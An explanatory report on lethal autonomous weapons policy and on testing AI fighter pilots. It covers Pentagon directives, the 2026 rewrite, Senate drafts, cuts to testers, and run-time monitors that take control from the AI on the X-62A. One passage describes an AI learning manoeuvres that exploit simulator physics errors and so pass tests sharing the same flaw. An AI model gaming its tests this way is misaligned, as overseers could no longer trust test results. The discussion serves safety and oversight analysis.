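According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing any. They have said only that it might have to develop them if its competitors do.

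Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military currently authorises no fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The directive is weak evidence for this, because it explains how to get approval and doesn't list approved weapons. The article acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying such weapons. It also mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build armed autonomous jet skis that could eventually meet the definition.

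The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress should therefore know more about these decisions than the public does.

### The rewrite of 2026

When the Pentagon last revised the directive, in 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that the new version clarified the process without adding major limits. The next revision may change more. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to review and update the directive. Its aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

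A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's recommendation, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the Pentagon had assigned staff to reduce civilian harm.

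Gallego's most interesting questions were about manipulation by an enemy. An enemy might cause an American weapon to kill allied troops or civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Ordinary reliability figures are a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a recognition system makes a dangerous mistake in one scene out of 10,000. That rate is low if scenes occur at random, but an enemy who learns what causes the mistake can recreate those conditions repeatedly.

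By law, the Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If the Pentagon has adopted a new version without publishing it, the committees should have heard about it.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that would write the existing review into law, so that a Secretary could no longer abolish it by changing a directive. The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Weapons would have to allow supervision, let operators intervene or stop an attack, include a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and record how they selected their targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026),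 in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would keep humans in authority over lethal force and never let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its supervision rule could still cause trouble, because one of the main reasons to build such a weapon is to let it fight where the enemy is jamming its radio. The rule would exclude weapons built for that purpose if it requires supervision throughout an attack, but it would change much less if a weapon only has to accept commands when the link works.

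The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than accidents and give an earlier warning. A repository would have made it harder for the Army to overlook the close calls that Patriot crews described after the 1991 war. It would also need to record how often crews used each weapon, because twenty failures in 100 uses call for a very different response from twenty in 100,000.

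The House's shorter version mostly orders the Pentagon to update its own policy. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The watchdog group POGO reports that an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46. The dispute was over the war with Iran, to which Democrats in both chambers objected (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), not over autonomous weapons. The two chambers had not reconciled their bills by mid-September, and Congress had apparently not passed a final act by early December.

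### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, led by a four-star general (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memorandum of 30 November under which the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but if Congress doesn't act, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

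The command's mission includes working with industry to build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, and Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service. The command might therefore help choose and buy the weapons as well as prepare forces to use them. Strategic Air Command had a similar conflict of interest in the 1960s, when it evaluated the reliability of its own missiles. The conflict makes an outside tester more valuable, though it doesn't mean that the new command would exaggerate its results. None of the milestones in Vincent's account concerns testing.

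### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the outside tester, to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by law, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

In June 2026, GAO found that the office's remaining staff were overloaded and short of expertise. This weakens the claim that the office lost only redundant work. It doesn't show that a defective weapon has reached the troops because of the cuts, but that would be difficult to show so soon, since the faults that testers miss often appear only in combat.

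DOT&E may face more cuts. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. At the same time, the Senate's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts to them.

The cuts matter especially for software that keeps changing, because under the directive, DOT&E orders many of the new tests after a modification. If the office is too busy to examine each update, the service that owns the weapon will in practice decide which changes are important enough to test.

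### Anthropic's refusal

Private companies have also tried to limit how the armed forces use their technology. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to give up contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon argued that a contractor shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

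In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

The phrase "any lawful use" matters because Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive it, and a use that violates it may still be lawful. Anthropic's terms would have stayed in force even if the Pentagon had rewritten the directive. But a company is poorly placed to make these decisions for a country. Nobody elected it, it can't see most military plans, and another supplier may accept work it turns down.

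Anthropic's technical warning reversed the pattern at Newport, where engineers insisted that their torpedo worked when its users doubted it. Here the maker doubted its own product and the customer wanted fewer limits. This is closer to MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who build a system see more of its weaknesses than the people who manage or use it. Anthropic had a reputation for caution to protect, but it also risked losing business by giving the warning, which makes the warning more credible than a maker's praise would be.

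### Britain and Article 36

British policy focuses on the risks of AI in general. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which applies to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for compliance. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

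Britain's approach can cover systems that the American senior review leaves out. If an AI program recommends targets and an officer selects them, the weapon that attacks them is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and exempt from the review. In Britain, the program would fall under JSP 936 because it is AI. Just Security points out that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after an attack, so this difference will probably matter more over time. Conversely, a weapon that selects its own targets by simple fixed rules could need senior approval in the United States but might not count as AI in Britain.

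The British government has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. Neither country's policy specifies how many seconds an operator needs or what information must be on the screen.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers carry out Britain's reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including when a service modifies a weapon.

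The lawyers ask, among other things, whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Answering this for a rifle takes little test data, but for a weapon that selects its own targets, the answer depends on how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and in what conditions. The lawyers therefore need the testers' results, and their review is only as reliable as those tests. Even if they find that some uses would be lawful, the commander still has to judge whether a particular attack is, given which civilians are nearby.

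### Certifying the weapon or controlling each use

Disagreements about autonomous weapons are often about where human judgment is most useful. One approach is to test a weapon thoroughly, certify it for stated conditions, and let it choose targets under those conditions. The other is to have a person approve every attack.

The case for certification is strongest when a crew has little time to decide, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado. Testers can study a weapon for months and repeat a difficult situation hundreds of times. Certification also allows the weapon to work without a radio link. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. This is plausible, but only tests of a particular weapon can show whether that weapon does so.

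The main argument for human control is that testers can't anticipate everything. A person may notice that a column of vehicles is carrying refugees even if nobody included refugees in the test plan. Human approval can also limit the damage from a shared fault. A thousand drones running the same faulty software may all make the same mistake within minutes, but operators who see the first few bad recommendations can stop approving them. Human approval also makes it easier to establish who made the decision when something goes wrong.

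How much an operator adds depends on the mistakes that person catches and the good attacks that person stops. Suppose a system proposes $N$ attacks, a share $e$ of which are wrong, and an operator rejects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones. The remaining wrong attacks and the lost right ones number

$$Ne(1-c) \quad \text{and} \quad N(1-e)f$$

In an illustrative case, an operator reviews 1,000 proposed attacks, 2% of which are wrong. Catching 80% of the errors reduces the wrong attacks from 20 to 4, but if the operator also rejects 5% of the correct proposals, 49 correct attacks don't take place. For a drone hunting vehicles near a town, preventing 16 wrong attacks would usually justify losing 49 correct ones, but for a battery defending a city, it would mean letting 49 missiles through.

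The formula also shows when approval is a formality. An operator who sees only the symbol the computer has assigned to a target has almost no basis for rejecting it, so $c$ is close to zero. Another camera, a separate radar or a radio call to headquarters can raise $c$. A rule that merely requires a person to press a button does not ensure that the person has any of these.

This supports treating weapons that defend against fast attacks differently from offensive ones, as the directive does. Commanders on the offensive can usually wait for more information, and they have more reason to, because they know less about the places the weapon is going. Even certified defensive weapons need human judgment, because somebody has to check that the conditions on the day match the certificate. An air defence system certified for a sky with few friendly aircraft would need a new decision when thousands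 of allied flights begin.

### Speed and independent checks

Supporters of faster approval argue that people also die because of delays. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a small attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets without a radio link. American forces that wait years for approval could face such weapons with outdated defences. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Software can also become less useful before it is approved, because the enemy changes its tactics.

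The weapons of the last century give some support to both sides. Postponed tests contributed to the Sergeant York's delays, and GAO found DOT&E's concerns valid in all ten disputes it examined. But checks can cause delay without being useful, and even Kendall, who valued DOT&E, thought cutting some of its work might make sense.

If three officials read a weapon's file in two weeks instead of six months, no information about the weapon is lost, but engineers learn less about it if they run fewer trials. Waiving the senior review is therefore less dangerous than it sounds if the service has already tested the weapon well and somebody outside the programme has examined the tests. It is more dangerous if the service is relying on the waiver because that work hasn't been done.

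FIDO's developers fitted hundreds of test runs into a fast programme because a run without a live warhead didn't destroy the torpedo. Small drones should be even easier to test. At an illustrative price of $2,000 each, a test that destroyed 59 drones would use up $118,000 worth. Checking for rare but serious mistakes takes much more testing. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks requires about 3,000 trials without such a mistake. That would cost $6 million in drones if each flew only once, but a drone with a dummy warhead can fly past buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles many times.

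## How AI pilots are tested before they are trusted

Repeating a test thousands of times costs far more with a fighter jet than with a small drone, so the US Air Force trains its AI pilots mostly in simulation. It checks the results mainly with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Since an upgrade in 2022, machine-learning software has been able to fly the jet while a safety pilot watches. The lessons are meant for projects such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside human fighter pilots.

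### Practice in a simulator

Most AI pilots learn by reinforcement learning. Many times a second, a neural network receives numbers describing the situation and moves the controls. A scoring rule adds points for, say, getting behind the opponent and deducts them for hitting the ground. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total score,

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The network learns by trial and error and crashes a great deal at first. Real flight data are also scarce, costly and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out.

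DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights called the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that switched between several neural networks, each trained for a different part of a fight. The finalists practised against DARPA's own programs, each other's software and expert human pilots.

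In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search explains how AI pilot software reaches a real aircraft. Engineers test it in a software simulation, then in one that includes real hardware, and only then in flight. In the X-62A, the AI moved the stick, rudder and throttle, and the jet's ordinary flight-control computer moved the control surfaces in response. One team took six months to go from training to flight, but others could take years.

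A network can also learn things that are true only in the simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first AI flights, in December 2022, differed from the simulated results. Shield AI (2025), one of the companies that supplied the software, says its AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. Test pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance, and engineers added that limit to the training, which the company says brought an immediate improvement. Pilots could catch this fault because they saw it happen, but a fault that appears only in combat would be harder to catch.

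### What the 2023 dogfights showed

The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). They culminated in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the AI began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from colliding. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

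This was an achievement because it showed that learned software could control a fighter close to another aircraft. It didn't show that the software was better than a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the Air Force wouldn't say who won.

Search explains that the AI also received the opponent's data directly, in a form that could consist of fewer than 100 numbers. In combat, it would have to work out the same information from sensors that may produce megabits of data a second, lose the target or raise false alarms.

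Over the 21 flights, the team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 5,000 between flights. If a single version had flown all 21 flights without a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights. There was far less evidence for the version that flew last. However, the number of lines changed is only a crude measure of how much the AI changed, since some changes may not have affected it.

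In April 2026 the Test Pilot School addressed the lack of real sensors by giving the X-62A's AI live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the AI carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many it attempted, so the success rate is unknown. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying an otherwise standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who could take over with a switch. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

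### A simple monitor for a complex pilot

The X-62A's test flights could be safe without proof that the AI was safe, because the aircraft has run-time assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the system's three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can check thoroughly, and a monitor that switches from the complex controller to the simple one when danger approaches.

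The X-62A's monitor dates from the 1990s and tracks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft gets too close to one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this kept every AI flight in the "low risk" category, no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The monitor also makes the AI's safety record harder to interpret, because Kohler says pilots never used their switch in the dogfights but doesn't say how often the automatic system stepped in.

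An abrupt switch can spoil a manoeuvre that was only slightly too bold. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they tested on the X-62A. Its computer keeps predicting whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes more of the backup into the pilot's command. In simplified form,

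$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does.

The system kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and position in all 14 test scenarios, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 19%, but a mathematical proof also shows that the method works if the model of the aircraft is accurate enough. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports success with a related system supervising a neural network, but only in the X-62A's simulator.

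Run-time assurance works best for dangers that are easy to define and measure. FIDO's 40-foot ceiling was an early example, since a depth gauge could override the torpedo's homing. A monitor can stop an AI from flying into the ground or leaving a permitted area, but it has no simple instrument to show whether the aircraft ahead is friendly.

### Shots at digital targets

A CCA has no safety pilot to take over, so its monitor must rely on backup software or a remote operator. The X-62A's safe flights are therefore only partial evidence that a CCA would fly safely, even with the same AI.

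The Air Force tested its first two CCA types in stages. Testers first checked how the aircraft handled while carrying inert weapons, then checked the data link between aircraft and missile. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. General Atomics' YFQ-42A did the same in November (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

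Both aircraft fired at digital targets, which existed only as data. The missile in July was also inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Firing one shot from each type was a sensible way to check that the aircraft could release a missile safely, but without a physical target, neither shot could test the whole sequence from detection to explosion. In Vietnam, the Sparrow failed at several points in that sequence.

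A person must still decide to release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The aircraft can then complete the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set. In Anduril's account of the July shot, quoted by TWZ, the company's software took in data on the target and an operator then ordered the attack. As with Patriot, the operator's approval means little if the operator's only information comes from the software.

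Trials of how people will command the aircraft are also under way. Singsit (2026) reported in October, in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. By the end of November the Air Force had ordered both types into production and planned to buy at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Buying early is less risky than it was with the Sergeant York, because the Air Force can replace software after delivery. But that also means much of the software it is buying hasn't been written yet, so nobody can have tested it.

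### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Test results are harder to generalise because the components' outputs are hard to predict, a small change in input can alter those outputs, and developers keep changing the systems. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI pilots, to later editions.

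A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts. To intercept an aircraft, for example, an AI has to find it, identify it, get into position, obtain permission, fire and return. Testers can examine each task separately and then the whole mission. They can also certify the AI for some tasks before others, so a commander might trust it to fly in formation but not yet to intercept.

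Testers then use statistical methods to choose a manageable set of conditions, and combine real flights with simulation. A real jet can fly against computer-generated enemies while other people take part from simulators on the ground. This lets testers rehearse a large battle with one real aircraft, though the computer-generated enemies do only what their programmers thought of.

Both guidebooks also cover calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Testers have to measure this separately for different conditions. Suppose an AI makes the right choice 95% of the time in clear conditions but 70% of the time when an enemy is jamming its sensors. Operators who accept 95% of its choices in both cases trust it too much under jamming, and an average over all conditions could hide this. In their debriefs, Shield AI's test pilots considered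 the related question of whether they could anticipate and understand what the AI would do.

Testing continues after a force accepts the system, because its software, missions and enemies will change. The guidebook on autonomous systems also warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. The Bureau of Ordnance could blame submarine captains when its torpedoes missed, but the makers of an aircraft that flies itself have no pilot to blame.

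### 60,416 test runs

Suppose five conditions affect an AI's performance in an intercept: the opponent's starting position, the opponent's tactics, the weather, the amount of jamming and the number of aircraft. If testers choose four levels of each, there are

$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

combinations. Giving each one the 59 trials needed to show 95% reliability would take 60,416 runs. At the rate of the April 2026 trials, 27 intercepts in eight flights, that would mean about 17,900 flights, and an update could require the team to start again.

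Sampling can reduce the number of runs. Any two conditions have 16 combinations of levels, and 16 well-chosen test setups are enough to cover all the combinations for every pair of conditions. Repeating each setup 59 times takes 944 runs instead of 60,416. But some faults appear only when three conditions occur together, such as heavy jamming, bad weather and an opponent approaching from below. Any three conditions have 64 combinations, and the plan includes only 16 of them, so it would miss three-quarters of such faults. It could also miss a fault that appears between two of the chosen levels.

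Random sampling has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare failures. If the AI always fails in ten of the 1,024 combinations, 59 runs chosen at random have a 56% chance of missing all ten. Because those combinations are only about 1% of the total, average reliability would still be excellent, even though an enemy could exploit them.

A simulator could perform all 60,416 runs, but then the result depends on how well it matches reality. The AI's failure rate in the air satisfies

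$$p_{\text{air}} \leq p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is its failure rate in the simulator and $d$ is the share of cases in which it succeeds in the simulator but would fail in the air. If 59 real flights, chosen at random from the same cases, reveal no such disagreement, testers can be 95% confident that $d$ is below about 5%. A million more simulated runs would make $p_{\text{sim}}$ more precise but would not reduce $d$.

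Engineers can often do better than this bound by finding out why the simulator is wrong, as missile engineers did when they studied the causes of missile errors. Lockheed Martin used data from its X-62A flights to make its simulation match the AI's behaviour in the air, according to The Aviationist (2026).

Training and testing an AI in the same simulator is especially risky. The AI may learn a manoeuvre that works only because of an error in the simulated physics, and the manoeuvre will then pass the test because the test has the same error. Similarly, the Mark 14 torpedo passed its depth tests because the depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo's depth gear. A second simulator built by a different team would help, unless both teams relied on the same faulty data.

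### Identical pilots and learning enemies

Unlike human pilots, who make different mistakes, all copies of an AI pilot have the same weaknesses, so a whole formation could fail at once, like Minuteman missiles with the same defective warhead. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running the same software on extra computers doesn't protect against such design faults. The nuclear industry has encountered them in its digital controls, and its established defence, described in *GURU* (2026), is to use systems of different designs.

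Buying two types of CCA gives the Air Force some of this protection, at least against airframe faults. It may also help against software faults, depending on how much the two types' software and training data differ.

Identical copies also share the same weaknesses. North Vietnamese pilots discovered that they were fairly safe just in front of a Phantom, and an enemy that made a similar discovery about an AI pilot could use it against every aircraft running that version. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for such weaknesses. Testers have the advantage of being able to study the software itself, but the enemy may have more time and know better what its own forces can do.

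*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* notes that most work on reinforcement learning for long-range air combat involves one aircraft against another. But the Air Force plans to use Collaborative Combat Aircraft in groups with human pilots, where misunderstandings within the group could also cause failures.

### AI agents at headquarters

Some military AI will plan and advise instead of flying. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. All eight hold less well for AI agents, which choose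 their own sources and tools, remember earlier work and pass tasks to other agents.

One assumption is that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. An agent that stores memories can behave differently a week after its test even if nobody has updated the software, so the evidence gets old without any obvious event to trigger a new test. Another is that testers can judge single outputs. An agent works through a chain of steps, each of which uses the results of the last. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only

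$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

of the time. The real figure could be better if the agent notices its mistakes, or worse if an early mistake misleads it later.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but that narrower claims are possible as the methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent stays within a defined mission and obeys rules that software can enforce, and measure how much its results vary between runs. Some evidence can come only from use, so they propose giving test results an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They don't assess how well people can supervise these agents, although the Pentagon's promises depend partly on such supervision.

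This is a review of methods, so it doesn't show how often any particular agent fails. But expiry dates seem a good idea for AI pilots too. Without them, a commander might rely on last year's test after the software, the sensors and the enemy have all changed.

### Faster tests and better records

Software has a great advantage over older weapons because engineers can test it much more often. Bell's engineers needed six months for 192 test runs of FIDO, while a simulator can repeat thousands of dogfights after every update. Real flights have also become faster to arrange. Engineers have switched the X-62A from one AI program to another in minutes, according to the Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a team can change the software after a flight, reload it and fly again within hours.

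The records are also far better. A submarine captain in 1942 saw a column of water through a periscope and had to guess what had caused it. An aircraft can record what its sensors detected and what commands the AI gave, so engineers can replay the situation with a corrected version of the AI and check whether it behaves differently. A rare failure in flight becomes a test that every later version has to pass, which makes each real flight much more valuable than a torpedo shot.

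These advantages should help developers find ordinary faults faster, including many that an update introduces. They help less when a team uses the extra speed mainly to change the software more often, because each version may then have no more flight evidence than before. The sensor readings in a log may also differ from what was really there. To find those errors, testers need to measure the positions of the aircraft and its target with instruments that don't share the AI's sensors or software.
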